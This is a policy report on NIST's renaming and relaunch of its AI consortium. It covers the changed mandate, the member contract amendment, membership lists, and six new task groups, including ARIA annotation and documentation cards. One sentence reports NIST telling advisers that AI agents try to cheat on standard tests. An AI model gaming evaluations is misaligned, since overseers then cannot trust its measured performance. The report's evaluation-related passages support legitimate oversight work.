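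The same day, the committee approved bills that would direct NIST to develop voluntary resources for documenting AI models and to support standards for tracing the origin of digital content. NIST had dropped the latter subject from the members' agreement.

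## From a year of public silence to a new name in May 2026

Between June 2025 and late May 2026, while the institute was changing names and directors, NIST appears to have published only one piece of work under the consortium's name, a report on an earlier workshop. The White House gave the consortium a new assignment during that period, but NIST took ten months to announce a plan for carrying it out.

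### The AI Action Plan's recommendation

The White House released its AI Action Plan on 23 July 2025, with more than 90 recommended actions for federal agencies. In a March 2026 presentation to its outside advisory committee, NIST counted more than 25 actions that named the agency (NIST, 2026). One was to convene "the NIST AI Consortium" to help establish a new measurement science for AI.

According to *White House unveils AI Action Plan*, an article from the privacy professionals' association IAPP, the recommendation belongs to a part of the plan on building an "evaluations ecosystem". There the White House described rigorous evaluation as a way to judge how reliable AI is in regulated industries, and proposed guidelines for federal agencies to evaluate their own AI. It addressed the national security risks of frontier models separately. The consortium's new job was therefore mainly to help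 people who wanted to use AI find out whether it worked.

The White House already used the name "NIST AI Consortium", although the official name was still AISIC. It is unclear whether White House staff chose the new name or got it from NIST. The recommendation, as NIST quotes it, has no deadline.

### What NIST published in the quiet year

The one publication came out on 5 August 2025, two weeks after the plan, and still used the old name. NIST's *Lessons Learned from the Consortium* describes a workshop in January 2025 at which about 140 experts discussed how to classify the tools that AI agents use, such as web browsers, calculators and programs that run code. Participants came up with seven approaches but did not settle on one. The approaches included sorting tools by what they do, by how much harm they could cause and by how easily people can monitor them.

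NIST then developed two example classifications. The first sorts tools by whether they help an agent perceive its surroundings, reason or act. The second combines an agent's permissions with its environment. For instance, it separates agents that can only read pages on the open internet from agents that can also change things there, because untrusted material could lead the latter to do damage.

A shared vocabulary like this could help developers explain what their agents can do and help outsiders report flaws. The workshop took place before NIST rewrote the members' agreement, so the text is not evidence that members did any work after the rewrite. NIST invited comments at a CAISI email address and did not announce another consortium meeting.

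The next sign of activity was a web page for new applicants, which NIST created on 19 December 2025. That was more than five months before it invited any, so it was probably already planning to recruit. At some point NIST also put the new name on the consortium's main page. An early version of that page, in which NIST promised to announce "new opportunities to join", almost certainly predates the May 2026 invitation. That version mentions a "collaborative research plan" but gives no projects or dates.

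In the March 2026 presentation, NIST listed a "re-envisioned NIST AI Consortium" under future work, alongside a revised AI Risk Management Framework. It also counted more than 290 organisations with consortium agreements among CAISI's partners, so it evidently considered the agreements still in force. None of the 28 slides mentions a recent consortium meeting or a current consortium project. One slide mentions a workshop on how agents use tools, very probably the one from January 2025, 14 months earlier.

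NIST was still consulting outsiders. It had received about 400 responses to a request for information on the security of AI agents, and was organising online roundtables with the White House science office on barriers to AI in healthcare, finance and education. More than 1,700 people registered for its March webinar on international AI standards. NIST presented the webinar series as a response to another recommendation in the Action Plan, to hold meetings on good ways to build AI evaluations. The consortium would have been an obvious place for such meetings, but a public webinar needed no contracts and could reach far more people.

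When NIST announced the consortium's new name, FedScoop called it the first news of the group "in some time" and wrote that the group's activities had been unclear since it was established. That description is fair for the period from June 2025 to May 2026 but slightly overstated for the first year, because NIST had published a summary of the members' December 2024 meeting.

No member seems to have publicly described a consortium meeting from those months. Members could have met privately, and the original agreement may have limited what they could say about it. Still, with more than 290 organisations involved, a busy programme would probably have left some public trace.

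### The notice of 29 May 2026

NIST relaunched the consortium through a press release and a Federal Register notice titled *NIST Artificial Intelligence Consortium*. The relaunch changed the name, revised the research scope and reopened membership.

In the notice, NIST (2026) based the consortium on the National Artificial Intelligence Initiative Act of 2020, Executive Order 14179 and the AI Action Plan. Only the act is a statute, and the legal authorities NIST cited for the consortium in 2023 already included the section of the U.S. Code that the act created for NIST's work on AI. The main change was in presidential policy, where Trump's order replaced Biden's. NIST also wrote that the Action Plan "mandated" the new work. That word is too strong for a list of recommendations, although a federal agency has good reason to treat the president's recommendations as instructions.

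NIST left its AI Risk Management Framework out of the new notice's summary. In 2023, NIST had asked for contributions that would make AI safe and trustworthy "through" the framework. By May 2026 the framework was awaiting revision, so it would have been awkward to base a new research programme on it.

In the press release, NIST also justified the change as a step towards its Strategy for American Technology Leadership in the 21st Century, which aims to move important technologies from development to adoption more quickly, in close partnership with US industry. The consortium would help build an "AI evaluation ecosystem", invest in science that uses AI, and promote American AI systems, a goal closer to trade promotion than to measurement.

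The notice also set out areas of research. PolicyRisk's *NIST Rebrands AI Safety Group and Opens Doors Wider* (2026), which appears to be an automated summary, lists 13:

- chemistry and biology, healthcare, energy, agriculture and communication;
- law enforcement and forensic science;
- cybersecurity, privacy engineering and high-security AI data centres;
- authentication of digital content;
- monitoring of AI systems after their release, automation and evaluation methods.

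Govly's *NIST Artificial Intelligence Consortium* (2026), a summary for government contractors, also mentions healthcare, cybersecurity and energy. The summary is not fully reliable, since it includes a webinar on king mackerel from an unrelated notice. But its list also fits the Action Plan well, in which the White House told NIST to start projects in fields such as healthcare, energy and agriculture, set standards for secure data centres and consider a formal guideline on detecting deepfakes. The consortium's research areas followed Trump's plan much as its working groups had followed Biden's order in 2024. On its page for applicants, NIST warns that the activities may change with "current NIST and U.S. Government priorities".

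The list surprisingly includes the authentication of digital content, which NIST had removed from the members' agreement in March 2025. If PolicyRisk's summary is accurate, NIST restored the subject 14 months later, perhaps because the Action Plan addressed deepfakes. But none of the six task groups that NIST announced the same day is devoted to it, so NIST may not have had a project on it ready to start.

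NIST also kept the option of creating separate groups for national security research. According to PolicyRisk, NIST alone would decide which consortium members could join them, under extra security rules, and would set the requirements for classified work after the launch.

### How the mandate changed

NIST has described the consortium's purpose in nearly the same sentence since 2023. The members are to help establish a "new measurement science" that can identify "proven, scalable, and interoperable techniques and metrics". The changes come at the end of the sentence, which gives the purpose of all this measuring:

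| Text | What the measurement science should promote |
|---|---|
| NIST's founding notice, November 2023 | "development and responsible use of safe and trustworthy AI", particularly the most advanced systems |
| White House AI Action Plan, July 2025 | "the development of AI" |
| NIST's new notice, May 2026 | "the development and use of AI" |

The White House evidently reused NIST's 2023 sentence without its ending. NIST then restored "use", but not "responsible", "safe" or "trustworthy".

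The shorter ending makes little difference to many projects. For example, members could have justified measuring how often a medical chatbot recommends a wrong dose by arguing in 2023 that it would make AI safer, and in 2026 that hospitals will not adopt a tool they can't trust. Research that might lead a hospital to reject every available chatbot is harder to defend under the new wording, because it would promote neither development nor use. The notice does not forbid such research, but it no longer contains a sentence that members could cite to support it.

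NIST also dropped the priority for the most advanced systems. Press coverage focused on the word "safety", but this deletion may matter as much to members that study frontier models. CAISI was already testing those models under its own agreements with developers. Without the priority, the consortium could spend more time on ordinary uses of AI in hospitals, farms and power companies.

The contracts still include one safety-related idea, security. The amended agreement contains a description of the consortium that members may use in public. According to the wording NIST quoted in July, the consortium promotes "innovative and secure" development and use of AI. Security usually means protection against attackers and theft, so it covers much of the work on cyberattacks and biological weapons but not, for example, a loan model that treats applicants unfairly.

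NIST reused more of the 2023 text in the press release, with a similar omission. NIST's deputy director, Craig Burkhardt, said the agency wanted to expand its measurement work by "harnessing the broader community's interests and capabilities" and so encourage "more extraordinary AI technological innovations". Almost every word comes from the founding notice, but his statement kept only innovation, the last of the notice's four aims, and left out managing the broad risks of AI, protecting "the public and our planet" and reducing uncertainty in the market.

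### Wider scope or less safety?

NIST presented these changes as growth. It called the goals "expanded" and "augmented", invited new members and added subjects such as agriculture and energy that had no working group in 2024. It also kept some safety work. One new task group would support a tool kit for assessing AI risks, and NIST was restarting the earlier group on chemical and biological security.

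It is less clear how much of the old work would continue. In the May press release, NIST promised to continue "some" of it. By late July, NIST was telling members that "much" of it would continue. The list of six task groups was the same both times, so the change from "some" to "much" does not seem to reflect a larger programme. NIST has not published a list of the projects it ended.

The press paid more attention to the removal of the word "safety". FedScoop described the Action Plan's recommendation as "continuing the trend away from safety" and linked the consortium's new name to the renaming of the institute a year earlier. The National opened its report with the loss of the word and contrasted Biden's aims with the 2024 Republican platform. The American National Standards Institute, a private body that coordinates US standards, largely repeated NIST's account in *NIST Expands and Renames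 Its AI Consortium* (2026).

The new name drew a quieter reaction than the rewritten agreement had in March 2025. Neither FedScoop nor The National quoted an outside researcher who objected to it. Critics may have felt they had already lost the argument, or they may have stopped paying attention to a group that had published so little.

The consortium now covers more subjects, as NIST says, but NIST also removed safe and trustworthy AI from the statement of purpose, which the phrase "augmented goals" leaves out. FedScoop is therefore right about the direction of the change. The stronger claim, that NIST removed safety work altogether, does not fit the plans for chemical and biological security, though those plans could still go unfulfilled if the group never meets.

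### Did work resume in August?

NIST gave different impressions of how active the consortium was. In the May notice, NIST wrote that collaborative research activities "are ongoing". Two months later, it told members that it expected activities to "resume in earnest in August 2026" and was "currently preparing" for research in the six task groups.

The two statements can both be true. In May, NIST may have meant that the consortium still existed and its contracts were still in force, and "in earnest" allows for some minor work before August. But the July statement is better evidence of what members were doing. NIST wrote it partly for existing members, who knew whether they had been meeting, and NIST had no obvious reason to make the consortium look less active than it was. The July statement and the lack of publications suggest that the consortium was largely idle when NIST relaunched it.

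There is no good public evidence that the August restart happened. NIST does not appear to have announced a consortium meeting, a research result or a finished document since then. On 20 October it updated the page for applicants and the list of members, but the update left in place a sentence saying that the first review of applicants "will begin in June 2026". The application form has federal clearance until 30 September 2029. Such clearances last three years at most, so officials probably granted or renewed this one around September 2026. The updates and the clearance suggest that NIST still wanted the consortium to exist, but they are weak evidence that it was doing research.

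A restart could also have gone unnoticed outside the consortium. NIST tells applicants that it will give members the complete list of activities, with their goals and outcomes. The amended agreement bars members from describing the consortium publicly in their own words without NIST's approval.

This is a retreat from the founding notice, in which NIST promised that the consortium's work would be "open and transparent and provide a hub for interested parties". NIST repeated the promise on the consortium's main page after adopting the new name. In the October version of the applicants' page, NIST kept "provide a hub for interested parties" but left out "open and transparent".

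### A super intelligence mandate under the AI name

The consortium kept its name when NIST adopted the term "super intelligence" elsewhere. On 20 October, three weeks after Trump's order, NIST still titled its updated list "NIST AI Consortium Members."

NIST has not explained the exception. The most likely reason is legal convenience, because the consortium's name appears in the members' contracts and the order exempts existing contracts. There was some political pressure against the exception. According to Giella, Trump has called anyone who does not use the new term "the enemy".

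The consortium's stated purpose did change. On the October page, NIST invites organisations to help "promote the development of super intelligence (SI)" and asks for expertise in "Super Intelligence Metrology" and "Super Intelligence Governance". Under Trump's order, even a project on documenting a hospital's AI software would count as work on super intelligence, so the new purpose is less ambitious than it sounds.

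This version omits the word "use", as the Action Plan did. NIST created the page in December 2025, before it wrote the new notice, so it probably based the sentence on the plan and later replaced "AI" with "super intelligence". If so, NIST edited a web page without making a new decision about research. NIST does not appear to have issued another Federal Register notice, and the mandate it published in May still refers to AI.

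## What happened to the members

In March 2026, NIST counted more than 290 organisations with consortium agreements, but its October 2026 member list has about 190 entries. Between those dates, NIST asked existing members to sign an amendment that changed the consortium's purpose and restricted what they could say about it in public. NIST has not announced how many signed, and no member appears to have said publicly that it refused or left.

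### Counting agreements

AISIC grew from just over 200 members in February 2024 to more than 290 by December, and NIST still gave that figure in its March 2026 slides. In the May press release, NIST went back to "more than 280", but it was describing the consortium's early history and probably reused an old number. The lower figure is therefore not evidence that members left that spring.

These figures count every organisation that signed, including any that never sent anyone to a meeting, so they are a poor guide to how many took part. The few attendance figures are much lower. About 140 experts attended the January 2025 workshop on AI agents' tools, so even if each came from a different member, more than half of the members sent nobody. That was a single workshop on a specialised subject, but NIST has not released the meeting records needed for a better estimate, as FedScoop pointed out.

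Some members also worked with the institute in ways the count does not include. In its March slides, NIST named METR, Scale AI, RAND and Carnegie Mellon, all consortium members, among the partners whose agreements gave CAISI benefits such as access to private benchmarks and proprietary data. It added the consortium's 290+ organisations at the end of the same entry. The named organisations had probably each signed a further agreement, so a member's closest work with the government's testers may have had nothing to do with the consortium.

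### The 2026 amendment

Existing members did not have to reapply when NIST relaunched the consortium. NIST wrote in its press release that they "must sign an amendment", and MeriTalk reported the amendment as a requirement, but NIST wrote in the Federal Register notice of the same day only that they "may be asked to sign" one.

Under the notice, NIST could keep some agreements as they were, while the press release implied that members who refused the new terms could not continue. The notice is the more formal document, but NIST's practice was closer to the press release. By the end of July, NIST had sent draft amendments to all original members "with active CRADAs". It has not explained what happens to a member that declines to sign.

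NIST also has not said how many agreements were no longer active. It told members that had not received a draft to search their inboxes and then write to its agreements office. It did not explain whether an organisation with a lapsed agreement still counted as an existing member or had to submit a new letter of interest. The March figure of 290+ suggests that few had lapsed, unless NIST was counting every organisation that had ever signed.

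The round was still under way on 30 July. NIST was then explaining how to correct drafts that misspelt an organisation's name or gave the wrong principal investigator, the person who leads a member's research under the agreement. Some members had changed their names or merged with other companies since signing, and NIST asked them for supporting documents before it would issue a new draft.

### Naming every participant

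A member has to name in its agreement everyone who takes part in the consortium. NIST applies this rule even to people who help only informally or temporarily, and to those who assist with the research but don't deal with NIST or another member. For example, if a graduate student labels data for a consortium project, the university has to add the student to its agreement.

The rule is probably not new, because NIST wrote its instructions as if members already had project teams on file. There is also an ordinary reason for it, since a CRADA governs who owns inventions and who can see confidential material, and NIST needs to know which people the agreement covers.

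The rule could still have slowed the restart NIST planned for August. NIST would correct the name of a principal investigator straight away, but it put off other changes to project teams until it finished the first round of amendments. New team members could not take part until NIST returned a second, fully signed amendment that named them. A member whose staff had changed since 2024 could therefore have had a valid agreement in August but hardly anyone besides its lead researcher allowed to work under it.

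### What members may say in public

The amendment gives members a single approved three-sentence description of the consortium. A member may state that it is collaborating with NIST to establish a new measurement science. The description also includes a disclaimer that NIST does not evaluate commercial products under the consortium or endorse any product, and a reference to the two Federal Register notices.

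In July, NIST answered a question about whether members could write "Member NIST AI Consortium" on LinkedIn or say they were excited to belong. It gave the approved text and added, "Any further public statements should not be made." It promised "appropriate action" against members that went further but didn't specify the action. Members may repost official announcements if NIST was the original source. Before publishing an opinion piece, a member must send NIST the draft for review by the consortium's staff and the agency's public affairs office.

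NIST did not specify which opinion pieces it wants to see. It most likely meant those about the consortium, since that is the subject of the restriction. A broader rule would require OpenAI or the Center for Democracy and Technology to submit every article on AI policy to a government press office, and they would probably not agree to that. NIST also did not say on what grounds it could reject a draft or set a deadline for its response.

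NIST has not published the original contract, so nobody outside the consortium can compare it clause by clause with the amended agreement. But NVIDIA, the Frontier Model Forum and the LF AI & Data Foundation all described their part in the original consortium in their own words. Under the amended agreement, as NIST describes it, each of them would have needed clearance to do so.

Some restriction makes sense. NIST admits members on a first-come, first-served basis, so membership is no evidence that a company's products are good. Several members sell software for testing AI systems or managing their risks, and customers could easily mistake "NIST consortium member" for an endorsement. The disclaimers in the approved text suggest that NIST was worried about this. An agency may also want to keep unfinished drafts and other members' confidential material out of the press.

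These reasons justify the disclaimers much better than they justify the rest of the rule. NIST could have required the disclaimers, banned the use of its name in advertising and protected confidential material, and still let members describe the consortium's work in general terms. Under the current rule, even a nonprofit with nothing to sell needs NIST's approval to tell a journalist that its task group has never met. NIST publishes so little about the consortium that members are the main alternative source of information. The restriction does not appear to cover members' own research, so a group such as METR can still publish its evaluations of AI models.

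### How NIST recruits new members

NIST began accepting letters of interest on 29 May 2026 for the first time since January 2024. It has set no deadline and expects to review applications about twice a year. Only organisations can join. NIST estimates that its web form takes about five minutes, and an applicant that has not yet chosen a project team can enter "UNKNOWN".

As in 2023, NIST chooses among complete letters in the order they arrive. But according to its July guidance, it first screens applicants under its "internal processes and procedures". It has not published the criteria, so first-come selection protects applicants less from arbitrary decisions than it seems to. An organisation that fails the screening may never learn whether the problem was its paperwork, its foreign ties or something else.

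NIST encourages organisations outside the United States to apply and puts them through the same screening. The October list includes Queen Mary University of London and the University of Genova. The consortium is supposed to promote American AI, but the administration also wants the United States to lead international standards, and foreign organisations are more likely to adopt methods they helped to develop.

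According to PolicyRisk, NIST would choose who joined any national security group, so membership does not guarantee access to all of the work. A member could accept the new limits on its public statements and still be left out of the research that most interested it. NIST does not appear to have announced any such group or said which applicants it accepted in its first review.

### The October 2026 list

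NIST's list of 20 October 2026 is the best available evidence of who belongs to the consortium now. It has 190 entries but slightly fewer organisations, because three universities appear twice. NIST's first list, from February 2024, has about 220 organisations. Roughly 130 of them are also on the 2026 list, and about 90 are not. Another 55 or so organisations appear only on the 2026 list.

| Kind of organisation | On both lists | Only on the 2024 list | Only on the 2026 list |
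|---|---|---|---|
| AI developers and platforms | Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft, OpenAI | Databricks, EleutherAI, Hugging Face, Stability AI | ElevenLabs, SpaceXAI (xAI) |
| AI safety and evaluation groups | Apollo Research, Center for AI Safety, FAR AI, METR, Redwood Research, SaferAI | SecureBio | Future of Life Institute, Gray Swan, Irregular, Vals AI |
| Civil rights, privacy and labour groups | Center for Democracy and Technology, National Fair Housing Alliance, Queer in AI | AFL-CIO Technology Institute, Electronic Privacy Information Center, Leadership Conference Education Fund, UnidosUS | Black in AI, World Privacy Forum |
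| Defence contractors | Northrop Grumman, Palantir | Booz Allen Hamilton, Science Applications International Corporation | Boeing, Lockheed Martin, RTX |
| Public bodies | New York Public Library, State of Kansas | California Department of Technology, Centers for Medicare & Medicaid Services | Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency |

NIST does not explain how it compiled the new list. It may have included only organisations that had signed the amendment, which would account for a drop of about 100 within months of NIST sending out the drafts. If so, some of the missing organisations might have refused to sign, and others might not have finished the paperwork. Alternatively, the earlier total could have included agreements that had already expired.

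Some absences probably have nothing to do with the amendment. The AFL-CIO Technology Institute and Stability AI were only provisional members in 2024 and may never have completed their agreements. A continuing member can also look like a missing one if it merged or changed its name. KPMG had its own entry in 2024, but in 2026 it appears only in brackets after Kaiser Foundation Health Plan, a separate organisation. This looks like an editing mistake.

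The names that appear only in 2026 are just as hard to interpret, because NIST gives no joining dates. The consortium grew by about 70 organisations during 2024, so many of the apparent newcomers could have joined under the Biden administration. One example is the University of Illinois Urbana-Champaign, the provisional member that NIST left off its first list. The increase in defence contractors might therefore reflect the consortium's new priorities, or it might have happened before the change of president.

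Nearly all the specialist AI safety groups from 2024 are still on the list, even though NIST removed "safety" from the members' agreement and then from the consortium's name. Between a quarter and a half of the rights groups and other public-interest nonprofits on the first list remain, depending on which organisations one counts, compared with about 60% of the whole list. Objections to the new direction could explain the difference, but so could a shortage of staff to handle the contracts. Bank of America, Pfizer, BP and Princeton are also missing, and there is no obvious reason to expect any of them to protest over AI safety or fairness.

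The National Fair Housing Alliance and UnidosUS both had good reason to object when NIST dropped fairness from the agreement in 2025. The National Fair Housing Alliance is still listed as a member. UnidosUS is no longer listed, nor is EleutherAI, whose leader, Stella Biderman, had commented to Wired on the 2025 rewrite. None of the three appears to have publicly explained its position on the 2026 amendment.

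Organizations missing from the new list may still work with the government. The clearest example is SecureBio, a nonprofit that works on biological threats. It was on the first list and is not on the new one, but in March 2026 NIST named it as one of CAISI's partners, apparently under a separate agreement that could have continued regardless of its consortium membership.

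## What happened to the working groups

Organisations that stayed in the consortium could choose among six new task groups. NIST announced them on 29 May 2026 but did not explain what had happened to the five working groups from 2024. It described only one of the six, the group on chemical and biological security, as a restart. Any other link between the old groups and the new ones is an inference from their subjects.

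### Five old subjects and six new groups

Two of the task groups serve programmes that already existed. Assessing Risks and Impacts of AI (ARIA) is a NIST programme that tests AI applications, partly by watching how people use them. Bias Effects and Notable Generative AI Limitations (BENGAL) is a programme of the Intelligence Advanced Research Projects Activity (IARPA), which funds research for the US intelligence agencies.

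| Working group in 2024 | What happened to its subject | Closest work in 2026 | Basis |
|---|---|---|---|
| Risk management for generative AI | Narrowed | Task groups on annotation for ARIA and on documentation cards | Inferred |
| Synthetic content | Moved elsewhere | No task group; other NIST programmes test deepfakes and detection tools | Inferred |
| Capability evaluations | Continued in part | Task groups on chemical and biological security and on evaluation methods | NIST states that it is restarting the chemical and biological group; the rest is inferred |
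| Red-teaming | No visible successor as a group | Some red-teaming within ARIA | Inferred |
| Safety and security | Narrowed | BENGAL task group, for intelligence analysis | Inferred |

The remaining task group will help draft a standard for testing, evaluation, verification and validation (TEVV). Its work overlaps with the earlier work on capability evaluations, but none of the five working groups dealt specifically with drafting standards.

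The only official restart was for chemical and biological security, which was not among the five working groups. It was probably a subdivision of the capability evaluations group. At their December 2024 meeting, members presented research on evaluating chemical and biological misuse.

Synthetic content lost the most, since it had its own working group in 2024 and has no task group now. NIST continues to work on the subject elsewhere. Its Information Technology Laboratory (ITL) runs NIST GenAI, a programme that tests systems that generate text, images, audio and video, as well as systems that try to detect such material. In March 2026, NIST also described a project to help forensic examiners assess deepfakes, and planned to release a first kit of tools and data in September.

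None of the six descriptions of the new groups mentions ideological bias either, though NIST had asked members to prioritize it in the March 2025 agreement. The word "bias" appears only in BENGAL's full name, which IARPA chose under the Biden administration.

### How a zero draft becomes a standard

TEVV covers the checks that show whether an AI system meets its design requirements and suits its intended use. A system can do the first without the second. For example, a program that reads X-rays might find fractures as often as its maker promised but still be unsuitable for a children's hospital because the maker tested it only on adults.

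The task group is to help with a "zero draft" on the subject, a preliminary text that NIST writes with outside input and then hands to a private standards body. According to NIST, people who work on AI standards had repeatedly asked for faster standards and for advice from a wider range of people, two goals that are hard to combine. NIST hopes to get both by collecting the advice before the formal process begins.

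NIST first chooses a topic and publishes an outline. After receiving comments, it writes a full draft, revises it in further rounds and submits the result. It plans to submit the TEVV draft to INCITS/AI, the committee that represents the United States in SC 42, the international subcommittee on AI standards.

NIST then loses control of the text. INCITS/AI has to propose it as a new project and SC 42 has to accept it, after which experts from many countries can rewrite it. Any resulting standard would be voluntary.

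Consortium members can influence the text early, but so can anyone who emails NIST. *AI Standards Zero Drafts*, a set of slides by Dunietz, the NIST scientist who leads its AI standards and guidelines group, lists the consortium as one of four sources of input. The others are email, listening sessions that outside organisations arrange, and a group that coordinates standards work across the government. The slides predate the first full draft, so NIST may have consulted some members before the planned August restart. They do not describe what any member contributed.

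NIST announced the project in March 2025 and published its TEVV outline that July. At the end of July 2026, the draft was still an outline. NIST intends the standard as a general framework that will not prescribe particular tests, so even the finished version would not specify how many children's X-rays the hospital should include.

### Labelling conversations for ARIA

The annotation task group will help build a toolkit for assessing the risks and effects of AI, for use in ARIA. Annotators read conversations between a user and a chatbot and answer set questions about them.

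NIST had already tried this in a pilot. Amironesei, Godil and colleagues report that five organisations submitted seven applications, which NIST tested with fixed lists of prompts, with people who tried to break their safeguards, and with people who used them normally. The three tasks were discussing a television series without giving away the plot, planning meals and planning trips.

These harmless tasks stood in for more serious ones. A plot spoiler, for instance, represented private, proprietary or dangerous information, and a made-up landmark represented any confident falsehood. An application could fail by releasing something it should have withheld or by refusing to give acceptable information, so a chatbot that refused to discuss television at all would not pass.

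The meal planner represented the risks of personalisation, "such as harmful bias". NIST (2025) published that description in November 2025, eight months after it removed work on discriminatory behaviour from the members' agreement. ARIA's designers may have written the description earlier, but they did not remove it.

Seven annotators made 1,582 annotations on 508 conversations. They judged whether a conversation revealed a risk, how informative and useful the answers were, how the exchange went, and whether the chatbot seemed confident, persuasive or evasive. Four of the five categories had only two annotators each.

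The annotators' judgements about broken safeguards show why the method needs work. Before calibration, they found a violation in 185 cases and none in 445, so about 29% of their definite answers were "yes". They could not decide in another 111 cases. In a smaller set of calibrated answers, 49 out of 267 (18%) were "yes". The two sets may cover different conversations, so calibration might not explain the whole difference. A company whose product faced such a test would want to know which figure NIST would use.

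NIST combined the labels with the testers' own ratings to give each application a score from 0 to 10, where a higher number means more risk. The example scores for one meal planner were:

| Kind of test | Annotators | Testers | Combined |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed prompts | 6.30 | None | 6.30 |
| Attempts to break safeguards | 3.74 | 3.05 | 3.39 |
| Normal use | 3.56 | 2.03 | 2.80 |

The meal planner's overall score was 6.30. NIST's published figures are consistent with averaging the annotators' and testers' scores within each kind of test, then taking the worst of the three results. If NIST had averaged the three results instead, the score would have been about 4.2. Using the worst result is sensible for a safety test, since good results in normal use should not hide a serious failure elsewhere. But it also means that a few fixed prompts can determine the overall score.

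Mark Przybocki, the ITL division chief, regards the combination of expert labels and testers' feedback as one of the ways ARIA differs from ordinary evaluations, according to GovCIO Media & Research's *NIST Launches ARIA to Redefine How AI Is Evaluated*. This combination also introduces human judgement, which is inconsistent. *The Role of Annotation in ARIA*, a presentation by Amironesei, one of the pilot's designers, describes accounting for the annotators' subjectivity as one of the programme's aims.

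The consortium's members could supply more annotators, compare their answers and write questions for fields such as medicine. NIST also wants to give some answers more weight than others and to show how uncertain each score is. It has not announced which of these jobs the task group will take on.

### What a documentation card would record

A documentation card is a structured description of an AI product. The task group is to produce templates for datasets, models, whole AI systems, and testing, evaluation, verification and validation (TEVV). NIST had been working on part of this since at least September 2025, when it published its *Extended Outline* (2025) for a zero draft on documenting datasets and models. The full draft, published in July 2026, is the best guide to what the cards might contain.

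Its authors, Amironesei and Dunietz (2026), in *Guidance and Templates for Public-Facing AI Documentation*, give a model's card eight main fields. They also offer a more detailed "default profile" to suit most organisations. Suppose a company adapts a language model to summarise hospital discharge notes and licenses it to hospitals. Under the default profile, its card might look like this:

| Field | What the company might record | Status |
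|---|---|---|
| Identifying descriptors | Name, version, release date, short description, and the model it adapted | Required |
| Intended use | Summaries for hospital staff; unsuitable for choosing drug doses | Recommended |
| Usage rights and restrictions | Licence terms and price | Required, because outsiders use the model under a licence |
| Design | Structure of the model; the notes it takes in and the summaries it produces | Recommended |
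| Training | Training method, with a link to a separate card for the hospital notes | Recommended |
| Evaluation | How often summaries left out an allergy, and how the company measured this | Recommended |
| Maintenance and monitoring | How hospitals can report errors, and when the company will update or retire the model | Recommended |
| Governance | Internal reviews and the policies the company followed | Recommended |

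A hospital would probably care most about the evaluation field, but the company could leave it blank and still truthfully claim that its card met the standard. The basic template is even looser, requiring only the identifying descriptors.

Amironesei and Dunietz kept the requirements few so the template would work for any organisation and any kind of model. Others can write stricter profiles. A hospital association, for example, could make evaluation results compulsory for medical models. Publishing everything also has risks, because details that help a buyer judge a model can help an attacker too. These are reasons for flexibility, but a hospital still depends on someone else to write and enforce a stricter profile.

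The rules are stricter for datasets than for models. If someone has publicly traced harm to a dataset, or to a similar one, the default profile requires an analysis of the dataset's risks, but it only recommends one for a model with the same history. A dataset's card must also disclose any personal information the dataset is known to contain, such as identifiable patient notes. But a company that cannot reveal such details may omit them when it documents its model's training data.

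The draft also covers only the model itself. If the company added a separate filter to catch dangerous summaries, the card would not have to cover it, even though the hospital would be buying the model and filter together. NIST left whole systems for later because it considers methods of documenting them less mature. The task group's remit includes systems, so members probably have the most work left to do on documenting those.

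The cards only partly replace the old work on generative AI risk. In 2024, members were developing a template for organisations to report how they managed risk. A documentation card mainly describes the product and may leave out governance, which covers the organisation's own conduct.

### BENGAL and the intelligence agencies

NIST describes the BENGAL task group as a joint effort with IARPA on misinformation, leaks of sensitive information, faulty reasoning and attacks. The group aims to let intelligence analysts use large language models with confidence.

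IARPA divides the research into three areas, according to IARPA's *BENGAL*:

- detecting false or misleading output without making a model worse at drawing sound inferences;
- stopping people from piecing together secrets from facts that are harmless on their own, and making models "unlearn" sensitive material;
- getting reliable answers from sources that are biased, incomplete or deliberately corrupted.

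For example, an analyst might ask a model to summarise a hundred foreign news reports, ten of which a hostile government had planted. The model would need to identify the planted reports, show which source supported each statement and avoid adding claims of its own.

This also helps explain why NIST took on "misinformation" after the White House told it to remove that word from its AI Risk Management Framework. Judging by IARPA's research areas, the task group deals with false material that could mislead an analyst, not with what people may say online.

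BENGAL was an IARPA program, not one that NIST designed for the consortium. IARPA invited proposals in November 2023 and closed the competition on 9 February 2024, the day after the Commerce Department announced the consortium's first members. The research was to run for two years from 2026. IARPA chose Carnegie Mellon, Columbia, IBM, the University of Pennsylvania and the University of Southern California to lead it, and Los Alamos National Laboratory to test the results.

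The list of partners does not include NIST, though NIST may have joined later. The role of other consortium members is also unclear. The competition is over, and the government cannot pay members under their consortium agreements, so they would most likely contribute test data, methods or advice.

### The two least defined groups

The AI Evaluation and Measurement Methods group is meant to identify and prioritize gaps, barriers and open questions in the science of evaluation. Of the six groups, it comes closest to the consortium's general purpose of creating a new measurement science, but NIST has announced no document or deadline for the group.

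Such an inventory might include problems NIST has found in its own research. In March 2026, NIST told its advisers that AI agents try to cheat on standard tests, and that security benchmarks often overstate how well models resist attackers who adapt. Another problem, from ARIA, is how to turn inconsistent human judgements into one score. A ranked list would help researchers choose projects, though members would still have to do the research.

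The chemical and biological group's task is modest for such a serious subject. NIST wants it "to share insights" on new ways to measure and evaluate AI, but the stated work does not include producing guidance or a benchmark.

Caution is reasonable because a detailed public test could help someone build a weapon. CAISI also works with other federal agencies to assess models for chemical and biological dangers, so the government does not depend on the consortium for this. The group may also have lost some expertise, since SecureBio is no longer on the member list.

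### Who directs the consortium now?

NIST announced in February 2024 that the consortium would be "housed under" the AI Safety Institute. By 30 September 2026, *ITL Super Intelligence Engagement*, a NIST web page about working with its Information Technology Laboratory (ITL), instead stated that ITL "has established the NIST AI Consortium".

As history this is misleading, but as a description of who runs the consortium now, it fits the new task groups fairly well:

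| Task group | Existing programme | Link to ITL |
|---|---|---|
| Annotation for AI Risks & Validity | ARIA | Clear: ITL runs ARIA |
| AI TEVV Zero Draft | Zero drafts project | Probable: standards are one of ITL's main areas |
| AI Documentation Cards | Zero drafts project | Probable, for the same reason |
| AI Evaluation and Measurement Methods | None named | Unclear: ITL and CAISI both work on this |
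| BENGAL | IARPA's research programme | Unclear |
| Chemical and Biological Security | The consortium's earlier group | Weak: CAISI leads NIST's testing in this area |

ARIA is the clearest case. ITL scientists and associates had written the plan for its pilot, *NIST Assessing Risks and Impacts of AI (ARIA) Pilot Evaluation Plan* (Schwartz, Fiscus and colleagues, 2024), by June 2024. NIST itself also supplied the annotation questions and procedure, so the task group will start from a method the laboratory had already developed. There is some staff overlap too, as Razvan Amironesei worked on both the ARIA pilot and the documentation draft.

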